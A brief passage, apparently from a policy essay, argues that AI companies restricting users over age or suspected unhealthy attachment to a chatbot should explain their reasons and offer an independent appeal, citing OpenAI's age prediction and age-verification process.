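A heavier burden protects only the people whom the company recognizes as informed adults. OpenAI predicts users' ages to identify those under 18, and adults it misclassifies can regain full access by proving their age. Users would find it harder to prove that they are not unhealthily attached to an AI. If a company restricts a user for that reason, it should tell her which behavior led to the decision and let her explain her side to someone who did not make it.
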